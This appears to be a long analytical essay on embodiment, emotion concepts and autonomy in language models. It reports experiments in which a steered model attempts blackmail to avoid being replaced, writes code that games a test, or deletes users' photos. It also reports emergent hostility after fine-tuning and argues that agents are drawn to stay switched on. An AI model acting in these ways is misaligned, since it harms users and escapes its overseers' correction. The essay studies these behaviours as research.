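### Growing up without hands or sight

People who never had the relevant experience provide a better test, because they cannot rely on old memories of it. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. According to motor simulation theories, people understand another person's movements by silently imitating them, so these participants should have struggled with actions that need arms and hands. They recognised, predicted and remembered such actions as efficiently as people with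 typical arms, though there was some variation between them. They also tended to see a moving arm as slightly ahead of its real position, except when the position ahead would have been awkward for a real arm. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign that the observer was simulating the movement.

The participants therefore did not need arms of their own to learn how arms work. But they had watched other people's arms all their lives, and their bodies could reach for things in other ways, such as with their feet. The experiments count against the claim that each concept of an action depends on having the limb that performs it, but they provide little evidence about a mind that has never moved anything.

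In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues asked whether people born blind, who learn about colour through language, understand how it works or have only memorised facts. The blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow. But both groups reasoned similarly about why two stop signs would be the same colour but two cars might not be. They also made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented, about which nobody could have memorised facts.

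The blind participants seem to have learned more from language about why things have certain colours than about what those colours are. Sighted speakers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow, since listeners can usually see it, but they have more reason to explain why a sign is red. Language models may similarly lack knowledge that people leave unsaid because everyone with a body already has it.

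### Human concepts in language models

Qihui Xu and colleagues looked for these gaps in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They took about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated and asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate them too. Some ratings, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions of the hand, foot, mouth and other parts of the body.

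The models agreed most with people on ratings that did not concern the senses or movement, less on sensory ratings, and least on movement ratings. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on ratings connected with sight. This is roughly what one would expect if language conveys some kinds of human experience better than others. The models came close to people on the emotional ratings, which shows that they can learn from text which words people find pleasant or exciting, though it doesn't show that they feel anything.

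Xu and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. A model may also have learned that people smell flowers but mispredict how a typical person would use the rating scale. The finding about images is more useful for the question of separability, because it suggests that a missing sense leaves a specific gap that more data can narrow. In a related study, *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, Jones and Trott found that models trained on both text and images were sensitive to the shape that a sentence implies. For example, a sentence that places an egg in a skillet implies a fried egg rather than one in its shell. Psychologists have used similar sentences to look for simulation in people, but these models had no experience of cooking or eating.

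### The case for an internal body

A machine that learns from pictures still has nothing like hunger. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, think this lack matters more than the lack of arms or cameras. They divide embodiment into an external part, which is interaction with the surroundings, and an internal part, in which a system constantly monitors and regulates its own state. Most AI research on embodiment concerns the external part, but they argue that models will also need the internal part to generalise as people do and to cooperate with them safely. Antonio Damasio co-wrote the paper, and the argument reached a wider audience when the journal *Neuron* published it in 2026, as McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*.

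Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who asks "Where is the salt?" A person who hears the question is aware of where she is sitting, recognises that the guest wants the salt, and gets ready to reach for it and pass it. In their view, the question triggers none of these representations in current models, which "merely label and classify". The example shows how much happens when a person understands the question, but it doesn't show that understanding requires all of it. Someone paralysed from the neck down would understand the request as well as anybody. A machine could also learn from descriptions of meals that people who ask where the salt is usually want it.

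Some of Kadambi and colleagues' evidence that AI models fail comes from point-light displays, in which a few dots mark the joints of an otherwise invisible person. People immediately see somebody walking or dancing. When researchers showed one model a slightly rotated display, it called the dots a constellation. Google's Gemini 2.0 also failed on simple displays. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though a small rotation could still mislead it. This improvement is a problem for the argument, because Google had not given the newer model an internal body. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better designs to overcome such limitations. They also acknowledge that existing tests measure only external embodiment, and that nobody has yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to these models.

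Some of the better evidence comes from experiments, cited by Kadambi and colleagues, with simulated agents that had to keep their internal states in balance. The agents helped each other only when the experimenters linked those states, so that one agent's need affected the other. This suggests one way to make machines considerate, but it doesn't show that a machine without needs would be worse at working out what somebody else needs.

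### Learning unfamiliar games

Common-sense quizzes have become less informative, because the answers, or something close to them, may be in the models' training data. GPT-4 got full marks on the common-sense questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, but an irrelevant detail about kiwis misled the models that Apple's researchers tested. Stored knowledge is harder to rely on in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small games that come without instructions. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The player has to explore, find out how the game works and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

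The designers assumed only the basic knowledge that Mitchell traces to infancy: that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, that objects fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two people completed. A model's score for each level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the model takes, up to a limit slightly above the human level. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

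When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, as a follower of Dreyfus might have expected from a machine trained on vast amounts of text but with no lived experience. Scores then rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness, the minimal software that connects every company's models to the games and carries forward only the notes a model selects. Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

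Memory seems to have been a large part of the earlier difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the company let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. The model still had no body, so lacking one cannot have caused its earlier failures in that game.

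How Astra played is also hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's account. He thought that internal representations caused the frame problem, and that a system using them would never keep up with what was relevant. Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on where the objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained in its plan. In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. Dreyfus could reply that a neural network determined what went into the notes, and that nobody knows how to state its method as rules. That is true, but the network also lacks needs like a rabbit's.

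Dreyfus's old complaint about micro-worlds would be a stronger reply. The games have a fixed format, and each is a closed system with a definite way to win. They contain only coloured cells, so the bettor's problem with the goldenrod cannot arise. Nothing in them changes until the player moves, so they don't test the fluent, real-time skill that Dreyfus considered basic. ARC Prize concedes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

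The games also require less autonomy than they seem to. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and refers to a player's own "intrinsic drive". Yet the standard prompt tells every model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model still has to work out what winning involves, but it doesn't need its own motive for trying. A patient with auto-activation deficit might need the same instruction.

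Training may explain some of the rise. The foundation suspects that models mastered its two earlier tests partly by learning from enormous numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it reports that a Gemini model correctly used the puzzles' colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. Companies could have prepared models for the new games in the same way, intentionally or not. The foundation tried to guard against this by making the private games different from the public ones.

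Even new games may be partly familiar to their players. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examines people who described their thoughts aloud as they played. Both people and language models guessed how some parts of a game worked before trying them, by comparing them with familiar things. For example, a player who sees a bar get shorter with every move may take it for fuel. A person who makes this guess may have once run out of petrol, while a language model can only have read about it. The paper suggests building future games whose rules contradict common sense, so that players could not guess them from experience.

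### Embodiment at second hand

People with bodies wrote almost everything that language models learn from. They wrote that coffee scalds, that stairs are hard work after an illness and that a host who keeps looking at the clock wants his guests to leave. They mostly left out what didn't matter to them. A model that learns to predict their next word therefore has to learn something about what they find relevant, much as the blind participants learned about colour from sighted speakers.

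Dreyfus's own wording allows for this. He concluded that a computer would need "a detailed description of our body and motivations" before it could learn to act intelligently in the human world. He assumed engineers would have to construct this description, and he thought the task hopeless. But people had already been describing their bodies and motives for thousands of years, in medical notes, love letters and complaints. A neural network could find the patterns in this material without a programmer sorting it into frames. If this explains how language models acquired their common sense, Dreyfus was right that relevance depends on human needs but wrong that a machine must have those needs itself.

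A defender of Dreyfus could say that describing hunger is different from being hungry, and that Haugeland's complaint still stands because a model may predict exactly what people care about without giving a damn itself. This difference matters for intelligence only if it affects what the model can do. It might do so in circumstances so new that nobody has written about them. The first people to live in orbit learned what was uncomfortable there partly by feeling it. A machine planning their cabin beforehand could have reasoned from physics and anatomy, but it would have had no discomfort of its own to draw on. This would be a real disadvantage, although engineers who had never been to space were still able to design the cabin.

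Researchers could also test the idea of second-hand embodiment by training one model on ordinary text and another on the same amount of text with descriptions of bodily feelings, needs and movements removed. If the second model were much worse at judging what is relevant, even in subjects such as law or accounting, models' common sense would depend on other people's bodily experience. If it did about as well, the patterns that matter would have to come from other parts of human writing. Removing the descriptions cleanly would be difficult because, as Lakoff and Johnson pointed out, even a sentence about rising prices uses a metaphor based on bodily experience.

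## Emotion concepts inside language models

Language models learn about feelings as they learn about bodies, from what people have written. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that one of these models has internal states corresponding to particular emotions. Strengthening the state for desperation made the model much more likely to cheat and to attempt blackmail. This looks like support for the view that intelligence and emotion come together, but a model may have any of four different relations to an emotion:

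- Knowing about it: the model can say what people feel in a situation and why.
- Representing it: the model has an internal state that corresponds to the emotion.
- Being driven by it: that state changes what the model does.
- Feeling it: there is something it is like for the model to be in that state.

A novelist who describes a murderer's rage knows about the rage and represents it, but doesn't act on it and may not feel it.

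### Knowing and representing

Models do well on tests of emotional knowledge. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six models five standard tests of what someone is likely to feel in a situation or how best to handle it. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the studies that first validated the tests. So a system can learn a great deal about emotions without a human body or upbringing, though it learns from people who had both. The tests don't measure what the models would do under pressure, and a person who uses emotional knowledge to deceive others might also score well.

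A language model can represent emotions in an orderly way even if it often fails to name them correctly. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked models to pick the emotion in Reddit comments from a list of 28 options. Google's Gemma-2-9B chose correctly about 19% of the time and Mistral-7B about 14%. They then examined the models' internal activity on the correctly classified comments, and mapped the emotions by how easily a simple classifier could tell each pair apart. The maps resembled one based on people's ratings of valence (how pleasant something is) and arousal (how intense it is). The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, or stages of processing, and in 17 of Mistral's 32.

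The resemblance is weak evidence of anything like emotion. People use "sad" and "lonely" in similar contexts, so any system that learns how people use words may represent them similarly. A more demanding test is whether a model's internal states respond to situations and affect what it does.

### How Anthropic found the vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. The stories covered 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The model was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

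At each token (a word or part of one), a model's activity in a layer is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. For each emotion e, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activity over all its stories to get m(e). They started at the 50th token, by which time the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions:

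v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) Σ m(k)

The sum runs over all 171 emotions. Subtracting the average removes what the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main patterns they found in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is the emotion vector v(e).

To check whether such a vector merely detects emotional vocabulary, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). In another version, the user feels great and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although the user sounded equally cheerful. The vector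 therefore seems to track the danger rather than the user's mood.

The vectors also distinguish the user's emotion from the tone of the model's upcoming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that called for a reply in a different mood, such as one describing a plan to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The emotions in the reply correlated at 0.87 with vector activity just before the reply began, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message.

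### What steering changed

These correlations don't show that the vectors affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting it from them while the model runs. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation.

The researchers first tested the model's preferences by having it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and giving each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model were equally likely to choose either of two activities,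 raising one activity's score by 212 would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, while lowering it by 303 instead would make the model choose it about 15% of the time.

For the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. Another test asked for a program that would add up lists of numbers faster than any honest method allowed. The model could cheat because the test lists rose in equal steps, so a shortcut formula gave the right totals. The cheating program checked only the first few numbers, so it would have given the wrong total for a list that began in equal steps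 and then broke the pattern. With steering at a strength of 0.05, the rates were:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These figures come from one blackmail scenario and one programming task. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% when they added it at the same strength.

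Steering the model towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain why desperation increased it. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of it made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. When steered towards desperation, the model also cheated in the list-adding task without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

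The "desperate" vector can reasonably be called a functional emotion, since it shifts the model's priorities. It affects behaviour in email, programming and conversation, so it is much broader than Simon's interrupt. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotion" more narrowly, for human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that these patterns don't imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. They add that other causes, some not human-like, presumably contribute to blackmail and cheating.

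### Emotion and problem-solving

Most of these tests measured the model's conduct, but an argument that intelligence needs emotion requires evidence about the model's abilities. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method called E-STEER and apply it to Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They steered the model along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10.

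Moderate settings usually worked best on logic, programming and mathematics, while extreme ones worsened performance. Slightly raised arousal improved the success rate by 4.7% compared with neutral, and the best dominance settings improved it by up to 14.5%. Low dominance made the model check its work repeatedly, which helped with easy problems. Higher dominance worked better on harder problems because too much deliberation could introduce errors.

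Sun and colleagues also built an agent with three modules, one each for planning, decision-making and execution. Its overall success improved by 28.0% at the best dominance setting, 16.7% at the best arousal setting and 16.0% at the best valence setting, a slightly negative one. The execution module changed least, apparently because it mostly used tools.

Selection may explain some of the gains, since the best of several settings will often outperform a neutral one partly by chance. But chance doesn't explain the whole pattern, because performance on logic questions varied 70.9% less when Sun and colleagues steered randomly chosen features instead of the emotional ones.

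E-STEER therefore provides some evidence that emotional representations influence how well a model reasons. It doesn't show that the model needs them to reason, because the neutral model could already solve many of the problems.

### Changing one trait at a time

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that engineers can change a model's traits selectively. If the traits formed one inseparable system, changing one should disturb the others and damage the model's intelligence. The researchers found directions in two small models for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts. Adding a direction produced more of that trait. After further training, how far a model had moved along a trait's direction correlated with how much of the trait it showed, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

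Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction for pain in 25 models. They tested how it affected choices in three versions of Qwen 2.5, after retraining them to stop answering that an AI feels no pain. With the pain direction added, the models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it. But adding the direction barely changed the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy on factual questions, which was 69% with it and 68.5% without.

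However, the directions for different states can overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain with a set of controls that included fear, the cosine between the pain and fear directions was 0.12. When they compared both states with neutral sentences, it was 0.58. In the second case, moving a model one unit towards pain would also move it 0.58 units towards fear. So the measured overlap between two states depends partly on how researchers define their directions.

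Training can link traits even more strongly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Although nobody had trained it to be hostile, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

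Mitchell could cite this as evidence of integration, but one of the experiment's controls suggests a different explanation. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code did not make the model hostile. What the code implies about the character who writes it seems to matter. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, so a model that learns to play such a person may adopt the rest of the character.

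The link would then be between parts of a character and wouldn't show that intelligence requires any of them. The retrained GPT-4o could still write code and coherent answers after its values had changed, which fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better than the view that intelligence and values are inseparable. But none of these experiments produced a model that lacked emotion concepts, desire or a self. They changed the strength or content of traits in models that had learned from people who have all three.

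### Imitation and need

A model can acquire emotion concepts simply because they help it predict text. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger can better predict the next word. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion vectors were active in similar ways before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The vectors also track the emotions of users and fictional characters. These findings fit the idea that the model learned emotion concepts by imitating human writing and then used them when it began acting as an assistant.

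If the model has emotion vectors because it learned from human writing, finding them in a capable model doesn't show that capability requires them. The model also learned to write about raincoats and weddings, but that isn't evidence that intelligence requires concepts of either. A system that learned only from mathematics or from its own experiments might have no vector for desperation.

But a trait that began as imitation may have become useful. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust argues that Claude's equivalents of emotion help it solve problems adaptively. She cites a long programming session in which the "desperate" vector became active as the model detected how much of its computing budget it had used, and the model then chose to be efficient. This is weaker evidence than the steering experiments, because Sofroniew and colleagues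 only observed the vector in that session. The model might have economised without it, just as a program can follow a simple rule to respond to a low battery.

### Whether an active concept is an emotion

One could also deny that these vectors are emotions. A person reading a ghost story can think about fear without being afraid. On this view, adding the "desperate" vector keeps the concept of desperation active, so the model writes what a desperate character would do. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could find vectors for many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness, which few people would attribute to a language model.

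Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how he behaves. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because an actor who plays a desperate man can stop at the end of the scene. But if the assistant is a character the model plays, and it sends a real threatening email, the fact that the model was acting doesn't make the recipient any safer. The difference between an active concept and an emotion may matter little for predicting what a model will do.

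Fear usually belongs to one subject and lasts for a while. A frightened deer stays wary after the rustling stops. The model's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they apply equally to the assistant, the user and any character in a story. This difference matters for whether the model has emotions as people do. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid or didn't express their feelings. It identified the right emotion among 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its responses were weak and occurred on passages with little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found such a state. They add that a language model can draw on earlier text at any point, so it may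 not need a persistent state to behave consistently.

There is stronger evidence that the pain direction is tied to one subject. In test conversations, it was more active when someone insulted or mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering, while the fear direction showed the opposite pattern. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the pain direction's increase over neutral conversations shrank by about half. Still, they say it might represent the pain of whoever is about to speak, which in these tests was always the model.

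The models also didn't behave much like creatures trying to escape pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues gave the steered 32-billion-parameter model a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. They conclude that the pain direction mainly disrupts the avoidance of harm and does less to motivate the model to seek relief. This partly resembles pain in people, since severe pain can make someone reckless, but it lacks the drive for relief that is central to human pain.

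None of this evidence settles whether a model feels anything. Rust compares the word "emotion" with "memory", which we use for a laptop because it stores and retrieves information, though nobody thinks it experiences remembering. She suggests that a different word would cause less confusion but admits that good alternatives are hard to find.

### What removal would show

Steering shows how a model behaves when an emotion concept is stronger or weaker than usual. To find out whether the model's intelligence depends on such concepts, researchers would have to remove them and test a wide range of abilities.

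Some studies have removed emotional representations, but they measured narrower effects. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that silencing two to four selected neurons in each layer sharply reduced how strongly a model's activity matched an emotion, and that silencing up to 128 made little further difference. This measurement does not show whether the model lost any ability.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen2.5 models and had them classify texts as positive or negative. On tweets, accuracy fell from about 87% to 78% in both models, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point. But the emotion directions carried much more of the models' activity, so removing them was a bigger disturbance. When Khan and colleagues made the disturbances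 equal in size, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even a large drop in performance on this task would be weak evidence about general intelligence. Judging whether a tweet is positive depends on much the same information as judging whether it is happy or angry, so removing a model's emotion concepts also removes much of what it needs to classify sentiment.

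*Persona Vectors* included a broad test of knowledge, with questions from many school and professional subjects. Subtracting an unwanted trait's direction from a trained model's activity lowered its score. The drop is more likely to reflect general damage from interfering with the model's activity than a dependence of knowledge on traits such as evil. A study of emotion would therefore need to compare its results with the effects of equally large disturbances that leave emotion alone.

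Such a study should also separate understanding other people's emotions from being driven by emotion. A model with no concept of desperation would misunderstand novels and negotiations, which would make it less intelligent even if intelligence doesn't require being driven by emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions for the current speaker's emotions are nearly at right angles to the directions for the other speaker's emotions. Researchers could therefore try to block the current speaker's directions only while the model is writing its replies, and leave its representation of the user's emotions mostly intact.

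If the altered model still handled mathematics, long programming projects and unfamiliar games as well as before, its intelligence would not depend on being driven by those emotions. If it got worse at all of them, and other disturbances of the same size did not have this effect, Mitchell would have much better evidence than the vectors now provide. Researchers would then need to retrain the model with the directions still blocked, because it might learn to do these tasks without them.

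## Capable AI systems with and without autonomy

Removing a language model's emotion concepts is difficult, but engineers can easily limit its operational autonomy by choosing what it connects to. The same model can answer one question at a time in a chat window or work for hours on its own. Goal autonomy, the ability to set or revise one's own final goals, is harder to study because it is unclear whether any machine has it. Enactivists, who think an agent must maintain its own existence, would deny that either kind of autonomy makes a machine an agent.

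Some researchers have proposed highly intelligent systems without either kind of autonomy. Critics reply that such systems would learn less and perform worse than ones that choose their own actions, so autonomy would return.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence could be a comprehensive collection of services, his term for systems that perform tasks. Developers mostly build such systems, but he argued that people imagine advanced AI as a single mind with goals because they model it on humans. The collection would include a service for developing new services. If no existing system could design bridges, that service would produce one that could. The collection could therefore handle any task, though nothing in it would need a goal beyond its own job.

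Drexler's main example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry improves translation, so the best system might have more knowledge of the world than any person. But if engineers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use this knowledge only to translate, because planning for next year would slow it down without improving its translations.

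Drexler also separates learning from competence. A surgeon keeps learning as she operates, but engineers can train a system and then release a version that no longer learns. He allows that developing general intelligence may require curious agents that explore and learn as humans do, but suggests that the resulting skills could then be applied to bounded tasks. If so, autonomy might be needed to develop general intelligence but not to use it.

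Mitchell could object that the collection is general only because people decide which services to develop and how to combine them. Her working group prefers a broader conception of intelligence that includes seeing how tasks fit together. Drexler does expect people to guide application development, and considers their guidance valuable. He also expects them to want some systems that plan and act in the world, but he claims that such agents would be optional products of advanced AI and not what makes it intelligent.

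### How a Scientist AI would answer questions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a single system that understands the world but pursues no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. A Scientist AI would have intelligence, very little ability to act and no goal-directedness. LawZero, the non-profit developing the idea, states in *Research* that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. Applied to desire and autonomy, this principle is nearly the opposite of Mitchell's view.

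The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. A theory gains weight by making the data probable and loses weight by being complicated:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

The inference machine doesn't pick the best theory. It averages the answers of all of them, according to their weights:

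P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the fish in a pond have died. With invented figures, and only two theories to consider, the calculation looks like this:

| Theory | Length in bits | Probability of the data | Weight | Chance that new fish survive with an air pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algae used up the oxygen | 10 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 90% |
| A tannery leaked chemicals | 12 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 30% |

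The tannery theory explains the data twice as well, but it takes two more bits to describe, which divides its weight by four. The system would give the new fish a 70% chance of survival. In practice, the system could not list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the result.

Bengio and his colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. By this standard, a program trained only to classify pictures accurately has no goal, because nothing in its calculation favours one category, such as fish, over the others, but a program trained to give one category double weight does have a goal.

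A system that learns from human writing could still pick up human goals by imitation. To prevent this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most texts into records of who said what. The system would then treat a letter from someone begging to live as evidence about its author, and would try to explain the letter rather than imitate it. It would also estimate whether each claim was true, separately from recording that someone had made it.

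The other danger is that training might reward predictions for their effects. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a panic that makes the bank fail. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after release, they might select one that made its own forecasts come true. A Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers would not influence which version was kept. It could still predict what would happen if someone published a forecast.

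This last ability is relevant to selfhood. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, calls it philosophically difficult to want an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 design partly avoids this difficulty by treating the release of a forecast as an event with consequences. The system would have to represent its own outputs, but not itself as a continuing subject.

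Training might also produce a system with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues give a limit on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor, one likely to cause serious harm despite a safety check on its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is modest, because nothing in training rewards such coordination. It does not measure either one. It also lists requirements for converting texts into records but gives no finished method. So far, the design supports the conceptual separability of intelligence and goals much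 better than their design separability.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do and carrying out the answers. Armstrong turned his imagined oracle into an agent in much the same way. This possibility is a problem for safety, but it fits the idea that engineers can add goal pursuit to intelligence.

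### Why autonomy might return

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier used Google Maps as an example of "tool" AI. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action.

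Gwern objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents because they want a task done, rather than instructions for doing it. Waiting for human approval also slows a system down. If a person accounts for half the delay in each financial trade, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. This explains why companies would build agents, but it doesn't show that agents would be more intelligent.

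Gwern's second argument is more relevant because it concerns learning. Suppose a botanist wants to find which of 1,000 doses of a weedkiller is the lowest that kills a seedling. If she chooses each dose after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range with each test and finish in ten. If somebody else picks the doses at random, she will need about 1,500 tests on average before she has seen both the lowest fatal dose and the one just below it. A learner that chooses its own data can therefore learn the same thing from far fewer examples.

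Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. It should therefore do at least as well as a tool, if it has enough experience to know when acting doesn't help. But that experience takes data and computing power that developers could have used to make the tool a better predictor.

Gwern's argument also defines action very broadly, to include choosing which part of a picture to examine and how long to keep computing. A system could make all these choices and stop as soon as it had an answer, so they require little operational autonomy and no goal autonomy. The 2026 Scientist AI paper likewise allows a separate program to run searches or use other tools. A learned component may even choose among them, if its success is judged only by whether the answer becomes more accurate. The system as a whole would then pursue accuracy, which is a goal in the thin sense,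 although the predictor would still pursue nothing.

A tool might also advise its users to give it more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks an AI for the best plan already has an unusually capable resource, the AI itself. If a hospital asked how to manage its supplies, the AI might advise the hospital to let it place the orders. The AI could give this advice without having any ambition, and the hospital could refuse it.

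Once a system has goals, it may take on more autonomy than anyone intended. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open. Suppose a delivery robot is equally likely to have any of ten goals: delivering to one of nine addresses, or being off. It can reach any one of the addresses if it stays on, but none if someone switches it off at noon. Staying on is then the better choice for nine of the ten goals.

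The example assumes that the robot's goal concerns what happens after noon. Drexler argues that instrumental convergence mainly affects systems whose goals have no limit in scope or time. A translation system whose task ends when the page is translated gains nothing by continuing to run. He also uses the orthogonality thesis to counter the usual fear, since it allows a highly intelligent system to have a small and temporary goal.

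### What long-running agents have done

The evaluation organisation METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that length was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The figure is human working time, so it doesn't mean the model ran unattended for 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

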